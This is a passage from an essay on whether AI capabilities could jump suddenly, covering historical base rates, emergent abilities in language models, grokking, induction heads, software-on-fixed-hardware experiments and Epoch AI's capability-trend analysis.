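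Sempere also disagreed with AI Impacts about the robustness test. He thought it excluded real jumps for which good data no longer exist, and he was surprised that the fall in book prices after Gutenberg did not pass. A strict test helps avoid mistaking noise for a jump, but it also makes old jumps hard to confirm, so jumps could have been more common than the robust cases suggest.

### From a base rate to a forecast

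For AI, Sempere raised his 10% estimate to about 30%, though he admitted he had no principled method for the adjustment. He put the yearly chance of a jump at perhaps 2% if AI is the kind of technology that jumps. A commenter pointed out that the rate of jumps over a technology's entire history can't be used directly as the chance of a jump at human level.

The chance of a jump depends on whether one considers a particular period of time or a particular level of ability. Sempere estimated that technologies that jump have a 1% chance of doing so each year, or about 10% per decade. Since about 10% of technologies jump, an ordinary technology has about a 1% chance of a large robust jump in a particular decade. A particular level of ability is more likely to fall inside a jump, because a large jump passes over many levels at once. In AI Impacts' trends, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of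 all progress on average, and 38% in trends that had at least one.

If 8% of technologies have such jumps, and the jumps supply 38% of their progress, the chance that a given level falls inside a jump is about 3%. Using Sempere's 30% for AI instead of 8% raises the chance to about 11%. These are rough estimates based on the assumption that a jump is no more likely at human level than anywhere else, which people who believe in a missing component reject.

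The hundred-year standard is also very hard to meet in a fast-moving field. Nuclear weapons multiplied the energy of explosives by 2,400. If a measure of AI were already tripling every year, the same leap would equal only about seven years of progress, too few to count as even a moderate jump. In the discussion of Sempere's sample, one commenter estimated that a secret Manhattan Project for AI might cost $1 trillion when ordinary projects cost $100 million. Training compute was growing so fast that this ten-thousandfold difference equaled slightly under four years of growth. So even if hundred-year jumps are rare, AI could still make a sudden gain large enough to surprise everyone.

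Another commenter doubted that continuity on a graph matters much. He argued that progress in large ships may have been smooth for European shipbuilders but was abrupt for the Aztecs. Sempere gave the example of radar, which improved in many small steps but still fast enough to disrupt an opponent. German submarines became much less effective after the Allies deployed it. A gradual advance in AI could have the same effect as a jump for people outside the leading companies who do not follow it.

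### Whether the history of other technologies applies to AI

Yudkowsky and Christiano's debate of September 2021 led to a longer exchange about whether base rates should count at all. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued that they should count for very little, because specific knowledge about a technology is a better guide than the record of other technologies. He imagined an alien telling people in 1800 that entirely new physics would one day allow a bomb that could destroy a city. How much more the bomb could destroy is a question about physics, he said, and the history of boats and buildings is almost useless for answering it. He saw no reason to estimate the effects of general intelligence from steam engines and telescopes, because general intelligence has already transformed the world once, in humans.

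The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah preferred to start from a base rate of around 5% for sudden jumps and then adjust it for whatever is special about the case. He gave the example of a claim that Alice, a stranger, has a fake skeleton hidden at home. The estimated probability should start low, rise if she turns out to love Halloween, and rise a lot if she runs a haunted house every year. Similarly, "entirely new physics" would be a good reason to abandon the base rate for bombs. He saw no comparable fact about AI, since he did not think the human brain was a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network.

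When Sempere objected that 5% was too low, Shah accepted 24% as a reasonable probability of a big jump at some point in a field's history. For AI specifically, his estimate was well below 5% before allowing for the chance that his whole way of thinking was wrong, and that allowance could easily be the largest part of the total.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, objected that if ignorance about a technology is enough to give a revolutionary outcome more than a 5% chance, Bensinger's reasoning also seems to apply to countless start-ups that promise to transform their industries, most of which fail to do so. Karnofsky cited the investor Peter Thiel, who had backed many companies with bold plans for physical technology. As far as Karnofsky knew, none had come close to fulfilling those plans. Bensinger argued that AI differs from these cases because human intelligence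 is a working example of what AI developers are trying to build.

Ngo agreed that facts about intelligence should weigh more than facts about ships, but he thought history also provides evidence about how rarely the people who develop technologies make great leaps of insight, and whether observers tend to exaggerate the difference between new inventions and old ones. This seems right, so the base rate is informative about how often researchers stumble on something like fission, but much less so about how powerful the discovery would be.

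Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, explained the remaining disagreement by comparing AI to aircraft. In Yudkowsky's view, the first AI with general intelligence could just start working one day, as the Wright brothers' plane just started flying. In Christiano's view, that moment had already come with AlexNet, and AI was now in a long period of improvement like the one that turned early aircraft into airliners. The historical data are consistent with both views. If Christiano's is right, the most worrying precedent is the Atlantic flight of 1919, when ordinary improvements to an existing machine finally made it good enough to cross the ocean.

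## Experiments on abilities that appear suddenly in neural networks

AI researchers can train the same kind of neural network many times, at different sizes, and examine it at every stage of training, whereas the invention of the aeroplane can't be repeated. These experiments are the closest thing to a laboratory test of whether a steady increase in computation can suddenly change what a system can do. In some of them, abilities appear abruptly.

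Much of what researchers measure in language models changes smoothly with scale. Loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next, falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and training compute. Researchers disagree about particular skills, which do not always improve steadily as loss falls.

### Abilities that small models lacked

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collects dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply.

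Arithmetic is the best-known case. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on 2,000 problems of each type and accepted only exact answers. The two largest models scored as follows.

| Task | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about 50% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80% |
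| Three-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 25–26% |

Memorisation does not explain the result. Only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions appeared in the training data, and the model often made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1.

A second case shows that people can mistake a lack of scale for a missing component. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. PaLM, a later Google model trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, beat chance without that change.

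Different abilities appeared at very different amounts of training compute. Among the abilities that models showed after seeing a few worked examples, Wei and colleagues put the lowest threshold at about 10²² operations, for detecting toxic comments, and the highest at 2.5 × 10²⁴, about 190 times higher, for Word in Context. This spread is evidence against the idea that understanding arrives all at once, but the evidence is weak because researchers had tested only a few sizes of each model and many abilities first appeared in the largest one. The thresholds also varied between model families. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM performed better than chance where larger models from other families had not, possibly because it had better training data.

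### The scoring objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose that an answer is L tokens long and that a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. If the answer counts only when every token is right, then

expected score = pᴸ

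| Accuracy per token | Tokens right out of ten, on average | Ten-token answer entirely right | 100-token answer entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 3% | almost never |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.97 | 9.7 | 74% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.997 | 9.97 | 97% | 74% |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.70 to 0.97, the average number of correct tokens in a ten-token answer rises modestly, from 7 to 9.7, but a score that counts only fully correct answers jumps from 3% to 74%.

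Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether these jumps depend on how performance is measured, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but set many more problems, even the small models did slightly better than chance. Some of the earlier scores of zero came from tests with too few problems to detect rare successes.

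They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified there appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. One requires an exact match with the correct text. The other gives a point on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability, so a rise in that probability from 24% to 26% can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The 92% figure would be more informative with a count of how often BIG-Bench used these scores overall.

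The objection explains many cases, but not all. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved in models whose scores were still flat, which supports the objection. But on three of those tasks, the loss began to improve faster at about the model size where the score began to rise sharply. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) scored partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave to the correct option. Performance on this measure, and on a second continuous one, still turned sharply upward once the model's general loss had fallen below a certain level.

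### When partial credit is worth nothing

Even where the objection is right about the score, it does not settle whether usefulness jumps. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, and a proof with one false step is invalid. For such tasks the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, so a smooth improvement in accuracy can produce a sudden gain in usefulness once accuracy is high enough. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task.

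The formula does limit how abrupt the change can be. If the error rate per token, e, is small, pᴸ is approximately exp(−Le). Raising pᴸ from 5% to 74% then requires a tenfold cut in the error rate, however long the answer is. If the error rate halves every year, that takes more than three years. Success on longer tasks therefore comes later, but it rises no more steeply.

Real errors are not independent, which could make the rise faster or slower. A model that learns to check its work might remove most of its remaining mistakes at once. If a model's mistakes instead cluster in a few hard problems, it will get many long answers entirely right while its average accuracy is still low.

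### Induction heads

Scoring cannot explain every sudden change that researchers see inside a network during training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied one that occurs early in the training of language models. It involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Two of them, in different layers, work together to continue a pattern. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they work as follows:

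1. A previous-token head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The token "sat" now carries the information that it came after "cat".
2. At the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer searches for a token whose record matches "cat", and finds "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" forward, which makes it more likely to be the model's next token.

The procedure works for any sequence, including random tokens the model has never seen together. Olsson and colleagues found that looser versions may match words that are similar but not identical.

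"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) tracked 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short early period. The model gained most of its in-context learning in the same period, meaning its ability to predict a text better by using what came earlier in it. This change produced a visible bump in the loss curve. When the researchers altered the network's design to change when the heads could form, the gain in in-context learning shifted to match. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of their in-context learning. For large models the evidence is mainly correlational.

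This is a good example of a missing gear, because the copying procedure needs both heads, and the model improves on many kinds of text once they are in place. But models of every size with at least two layers go through this change early in training, so it doesn't cause a jump between one finished model and the next.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports another abrupt change during training. Several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same time, which would be unlikely if harsh scoring alone caused the change.

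### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks to learn simple rules. A network could fit its training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones, then reach perfect accuracy on the new ones after much more training.

To find out what happens in between, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took such a network apart. Its task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The finished network used this method:

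1. It represents each number as an angle on a circle.
2. It combines the two angles, using standard trigonometric identities, to get the angle for their sum.
3. For every possible answer, it calculates a wave that peaks when that answer equals the sum.
4. It does this at five different frequencies and adds the waves together. They reinforce one another at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

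The network built this method long before its test score showed any sign of it. (An epoch is one pass through the training examples.)

| Epochs | Inside the network | Results on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | It memorises the training examples | Poor |
| 1,400–9,400 | The circular method gradually forms alongside the memorised answers | Still poor |
| 9,400–14,000 | The memorised answers fade away | Suddenly near perfect |

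Weight decay, which pushes a network's parameters towards small values throughout training, caused the change. The circular method gives the right answers with smaller parameters than memorisation needs, so training slowly shifts the network from memorisation to the circular method. Nanda and colleagues tracked this shift by deleting the five key frequencies from the network's output and testing it on the training examples. The deletion harmed performance steadily more between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, although the intact network's results hardly changed.

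So a sudden change in behaviour can follow thousands of training steps of gradual change inside the network. This offers some hope of warning before a jump, but the researchers had to understand the method the network eventually learned before they knew what to measure. Even then, they could not predict when the jump would come.

Grokking also depends on the training conditions. The network did not grok this task without weight decay or some similar pressure, and with enough training data the long delay disappeared. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in the simple mathematical tasks where it was first found. Large language models may rarely meet these conditions during their main training. Brown and colleagues found that even the largest GPT-3 model did not significantly overfit its training data, whereas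 a grokking network starts by memorising all of its training data.

### The same network trained many times

Most charts of emergent abilities show one model of each size, because large models are expensive to train. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small networks of each size to add long numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. The networks trained on numbers with up to 35 digits and were tested on numbers with 40.

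At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some copies largely succeeding and others failing. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the networks grew. Suppose the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. A researcher who trains one network of each size may well see two failures followed by two successes, and report a threshold that would have appeared at a different size with another set of random seeds.

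This finding doesn't fully support either side of the scoring dispute. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure, so each network really had either learned the skill or failed to learn it. But the size at which a single series of models appears to jump depends partly on luck. The networks also had to reach a real minimum size. Successful copies first appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer, well before most copies succeeded.

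The same study helps to explain one of the broadest leaps in Wei and colleagues' collection. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from law to mathematics. Models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better. Zhao and colleagues attribute the abruptness to models learning to answer in the required format, rather than to a sudden gain in broad knowledge. They reset the last layer of a half-billion-parameter model in 80 different ways and retrained each version on text that included some exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the text, some versions scored near zero because they did not give valid answers, and the others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. A model three times larger learned the format every time.

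Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of sudden jumps inside Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and trained each with ten different random seeds. Some of the small models never learned to repeat a sequence, while all models of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned the skill earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds. In each run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next.

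Baherwani and colleagues then ran an experiment that was, in effect, a direct test for a missing component. They recorded which earlier tokens the attention heads drew on just after the jump, and imposed the patterns of 16 important heads on the version of the model saved just before it. Most of the ability appeared immediately, with no further training. The other components were already in place before the jump, but the model had not yet learned which tokens to attend to.

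### Whether anyone can see a jump coming

Jumps would be less worrying if developers could forecast them from smaller models. The usual approach is to predict a larger model's loss, which can be done fairly reliably, and then use that loss to estimate the model's score on a task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) followed a smooth, predictable trend.

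The other 28 tasks showed five kinds of irregularity. On some, scores jumped suddenly. On others, the models got worse as their loss improved, or their scores rose and fell, were very noisy or showed no trend. The pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. One test of common sense gave an erratic curve in one study and a clean trend in another, which used different answer choices and model designs. An irregular curve may therefore be due more to the test than to the model.

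Better methods make task scores somewhat more predictable. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, separated easy questions from hard ones. As models grew, results on hard questions first got worse and then better, while results on easy questions improved, dipped and improved again. The opposite movements cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat until both groups were improving. Wu and Lo used the curves for the two groups to predict where the overall score would take off. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts task scores from the losses on individual tokens instead of their average. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were 44% better than those of a standard formula.

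The original dispute has narrowed. All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps reported in 2022, but networks acquire some skills abruptly however those skills are measured. Forecasters can sometimes find the gradual change behind a jump, usually once they know which skill to examine.

### From one skill to overall ability

Suppose a model's overall ability is the average of 1,000 skills, each of which switches on completely at its own moment. Each switch raises the average by only 0.1 percentage points, so overall ability climbs smoothly even though each skill appears suddenly. But if 300 of the skills need the same missing component, the average jumps by 30 points when the model acquires it. The random timing that Baherwani and colleagues observed supports the smooth case for skills that have little in common. Induction heads show that skills can share a component. Experiments of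 this kind don't show how many of the skills that separate current AI from human-level AI depend on a shared component.

A jump that looks sudden on a chart of model size can also take a long time. The two GPT-3 models in the arithmetic test differed about 13-fold in training compute. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, that gap represents nearly two years of growth, and the chart has no points in between. AI Impacts' formula is little help here because it divides by the past rate of progress, which is almost zero for a score that has been stuck near zero. Finding out whether the best systems have ever jumped in overall capability requires measurements of successive frontier models.

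Abrupt changes within a single training run matter most to the developer, who might find an ability in one day's saved model that the previous day's lacked. Byrnes's scenario, in which a system reaches superintelligence within one run, requires an enormous change of this kind. The experiments show that a widely useful ability can develop in a small fraction of a run. But that ability was only continuing a repeated pattern, and the largest Pythia model in the seed experiments had less than 1/400 as many parameters as GPT-3.

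## Experiments running better software on fixed hardware

Researchers can estimate the size of a past hardware overhang by running a newer program at the speed of an older machine and comparing it with programs from that machine's era.

### Chess at the speed of a 1994 desktop

In a 2020 online post, one experimenter tried this with Stockfish 8, a leading chess program of 2016 that used no neural network. The experimenter simulated older, slower computers by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could search, then used about 10,000 games against older programs and slowed-down copies of itself to rate it at each speed.

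| Share of modern speed | Stockfish 8's rating |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 3407 |
| 1/32 | 3260 |
| 1/512 | 3051 |
| 1/2,048 | 2831 |
| 1/32,768 | 1910 |

When slowed to roughly the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994, Stockfish 8 played at a rating of about 2850, which was Kasparov's rating when he lost to Deep Blue in 1997. Deep Blue had needed 480 special-purpose chess chips. The best program's rating did not pass the best human's until 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. So if someone had written Stockfish 8 in 1994, desktop chess would have reached that level 12 years early, enough for a moderate discontinuity. Programmers instead found the improvements over many years, and ratings rose steadily.

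The estimate is probably a little too high. The experimenter let Stockfish use a gigabyte of memory, almost unheard of on a 486, but thought this made less than a year's difference. Old processors also searched only about half as many positions as their nominal speed suggested, which accounts for about another 18 months. A commenter raised the more basic problem that the test shows chess had an overhang in the 1990s, but not whether it still has one. Chess may be simple enough that programmers have now found most of the possible improvements. Programmers in 1994 also lacked the fast machines that later programmers used to test their ideas.

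A follow-up post, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), describes the reverse experiment. It first tested Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against Stockfish, but Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the result couldn't show how far behind Rebel was. It then compared two versions of Stockfish. The 2013 version needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the 2021 version, which means the computing power needed for a given standard of play halved about every 19 months. Over the same period, affordable home computers became only about eight times faster at running the 2013 version, so better algorithms accounted for 50–70% of the gain in rating. All the games were very fast, and the results might differ at tournament speed.

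Other software has improved in a similar way. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of programs that solve logic problems. Programs from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware. But the paper also cites a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, many of which had barely improved.

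### Hex and the price of thinking longer

Spare hardware can train a larger model or run an existing one for longer on each task. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how well one substitutes for the other in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and rated them against a program that plays perfectly at those sizes.

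Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 rating points. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Jones had wondered whether performance would spike, which might mean that a network had found some key insight, but he saw no spikes. He warned that his results might be peculiar to Hex, but *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

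Before each move, an AlphaZero player explores a tree of possible continuations, and a bigger tree takes more computation. On the 9×9 board, Jones found that a network trained with a tenth of the compute could play equally well if it had about 15 times as much compute at run time. He had expected run-time compute to be worth much less than training compute. He thought it could replace training so easily because training has to prepare a network for every position, whereas a search only has to deal with the one on the board.

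The table applies this exchange rate to the earlier example of a developer whose training chips can run 760,000 copies of a model. It assumes, as before, that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year.

| Extra compute per task | Equivalent increase in training compute | Years of growth in training runs | Copies the chips can still run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15× | 10× | 1.7 | 51,000 |
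| 225× | 100× | 3.3 | 3,400 |
| 11 million× | 1 million× | 10 | none |

Jones tested trees of 1 to 512 positions, so the last row goes far beyond his data. It also overstates the gains, because each network's improvement levelled off as its tree grew. If general AI followed a similar rule, a developer could gain a few years of progress by using more compute at run time, but would have to stop running most of its copies.

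Spending at run time can also make progress less surprising. A developer can spend 15 times as much on a few tasks and see roughly what a model with ten times the training compute will do routinely, before anyone trains it. Language models already offer something like this exchange. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth about ten times as much pretraining compute, at a much higher running cost. (Pretraining is a model's main training, on large amounts of text.)

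### How much of the gain appears only at large scale

For language models, researchers usually measure how much training compute a better method saves. A method that reaches the same performance with half the compute has a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months). Over nine years, that rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold. They did not observe a gain that large in their data, and they warned that some recent methods might do little for small models.

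Gundlach and colleagues trained small networks with and without particular improvements to measure how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the older design that the transformer replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7. Even with published estimates for improvements they did not test, such as better data, the total gain was below 100-fold.

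Much more of the gain appeared in experiments with larger networks. A transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's as compute increases, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one, and extrapolating to 2017 compute levels gave about 77-fold. At 2023 levels, the total gain from all improvements was 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for 88% of that gain.

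These figures rest on a long extrapolation, since the largest network in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Small errors in the measured slopes could change the multipliers a lot, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. The result also means that measured progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger transformers with one later improvement seems to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no progress when compared with ordinary transformers, over which it has a constant twofold advantage.

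If future methods behave the same way, a small team with a few chips would get little from them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over a decade for very small training runs, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware. But their result also suggests how a jump could happen. A method that looks ordinary in a small experiment might be far better on a large cluster, and some methods might look worse until someone scales them up. Developers could overlook such a method for years, then get most of its benefit in one large training run.

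### Estimates from 2026

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is close to a pure test of better software on fixed hardware. Contestants train a small model to a set loss as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The original code took 45 minutes in 2024, and by January 2025 the record was 3 minutes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* reported a record of 81.2 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than the previous one.

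The total speed-up is about 33-fold. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach spreads it over the years since GPT-2 appeared in 2019 and gets about 1.6-fold a year. Counting from 2024 gives nearly sixfold a year. A 15-fold speed-up came in less than a year, once people began competing. This is some evidence that possible improvements can accumulate on a neglected problem and then be made quickly, although the contestants could borrow years of published ideas. They also made the gains through a long series of records, most of them small, and the contest's founder does not expect every trick to work on larger models.

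The contest keeps the training data fixed, but better data may matter more than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and public collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. For small models, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, much less than the 44 that multiplying the two separate factors would give. Patel and Han think the newer designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit their experiment could not measure.

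Some of the gain from better data also depends on having a stronger model first. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which learned from a larger, already trained model, BERT, and kept 97% of its capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Gains of this kind make existing abilities cheaper and help weaker developers catch up, but they do not make the best model more capable.

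Differences between companies have a similar effect. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. A trailing company that learned its rival's private methods could improve very suddenly, without any change in the best available AI. The study attributes most progress at the frontier to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry brought a 7.5-fold gain.

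Existing estimates of the overall rate still differ by an order of magnitude, as Tadepalli notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, now guesses in the Epoch AI essay that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. His figure includes post-training, in which developers refine a trained model with methods such as reinforcement learning. Byrnes estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer itself, probably total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He counts data, longer documents and hardware-specific tuning separately.

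Byrnes thinks a low figure supports his forecast of a sudden leap. A replacement for LLMs could mature quickly if researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they start on a new approach, but it would mature slowly if they need thousands of person-years to find a long list of improvements, as Greenblatt expects. The speedrun partly fits Byrnes's view, since the gain was 15-fold in the first year and a little over twofold in the next 16 months. But the contestants were refining a design that thousands of researchers had already worked on, which would not be true of a new kind of AI.

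The number of years of progress such a gain represents depends heavily on the trend used to convert it. If the transformer provided a 77-fold gain in 2017, it represented about four years of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate, but 17 years at Byrnes's rate of 30% a year. Neither trend includes the fourfold yearly growth in the size of training runs. If that growth is added to Byrnes's rate, the transformer represented less than three years of progress in what the best models could do.

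### What a four-year delay would release

Suppose that the compute needed for a given performance normally halves every eight months, but that researchers find nothing for four years and then make all the missing improvements in one discovery. Four years contain six periods of eight months, so the surplus is

2⁶ = 64

A developer could then get 64 times as much from the machines it already had. The result depends heavily on the rate.

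| Source of the rate | Yearly gain | Surplus after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, core algorithms only | 1.3× | 3× |
| Gundlach, speedrun | 1.6× | 7× |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 2.8× | 64× |
| Epoch AI, all training | 10× | 10,000× |

If training runs kept growing fourfold a year during the delay, a 64-fold surplus would equal three years of growth, and a 10,000-fold surplus would equal between six and seven. Both would be startling, but neither reaches the ten-year threshold.

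Improvements rarely accumulate unused in this way. Byrnes quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that frontier companies often find efficiency improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold, and occasionally 10-fold. A 64-fold gain would take 23 of the 1.2-fold improvements, or about one every two months for four years. A developer that adopts each of these as it arrives and uses the savings to train a larger model never has more than a 20% surplus. Even a tenfold improvement equals only 27 months of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate.

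Gradual discovery would still leave a surplus if a small group made the same 23 discoveries on an approach that no large developer was following. The whole 64-fold gain would then come at once, when someone first ran the finished method on a large cluster.

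## Whether frontier AI models have jumped above their trend

Each newly released model usually combines better methods with more computing power, so the most direct way to look for a jump is to compare successive frontier models, the most capable ones at each date. Epoch AI finds that models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, so a longer record has to combine many benchmarks.

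### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins them with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumes that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.2, models with capabilities of 130, 140, 150 and 160 would score 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to match the known results as closely as possible. Two models can be compared even if they haven't been run on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them.

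The units are arbitrary, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) to 150. In theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

A time horizon has a more concrete unit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model succeeds less often on longer tasks, and its 50% time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its success rate crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model needs. Because horizons have grown roughly exponentially, researchers plot their logarithm, which turns a constant doubling time into a straight line. When Epoch launched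 its index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon.

### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a change in the rate of progress on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. The others were a line that could bend, four smoothly accelerating curves, and a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A flexible curve can fit the past well and still forecast badly, so Epoch scored the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a starting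 date (June 2024 for the ECI), measured the forecast errors over the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process.

The pair of lines did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models began with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate. The pair of lines also requires sorting the models into two groups, and a forecaster in June 2024 could not have known that a second line was about to begin. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line did best, but only about a year of data came before the first reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

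Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated progress at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. Comparing the two fitted lines separates the jump in level from the change in rate. The table's second row extends the older line past February 2025, where Epoch ended it.

| | Older line | Reasoning line | Gap | Years of progress at the older rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
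| September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| June 2026 | 143.7 | 162.0 | 18.2 | 2.8 |

The initial jump was worth about nine months of progress. It accounts for only a quarter of the gap in June 2026, and the faster rate accounts for the rest.

The size of the jump depends on which past trend one uses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record of 130.0 when OpenAI released its first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, the latter of which scored 136.6. By AI Impacts' formula, with the older line's slope of 6.4 points a year, that was a discontinuity of about ten months. But the record had risen by only 3.8 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 3 points a year. At that rate, the discontinuity was about two years. The two-year figure is uncertain because the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130.

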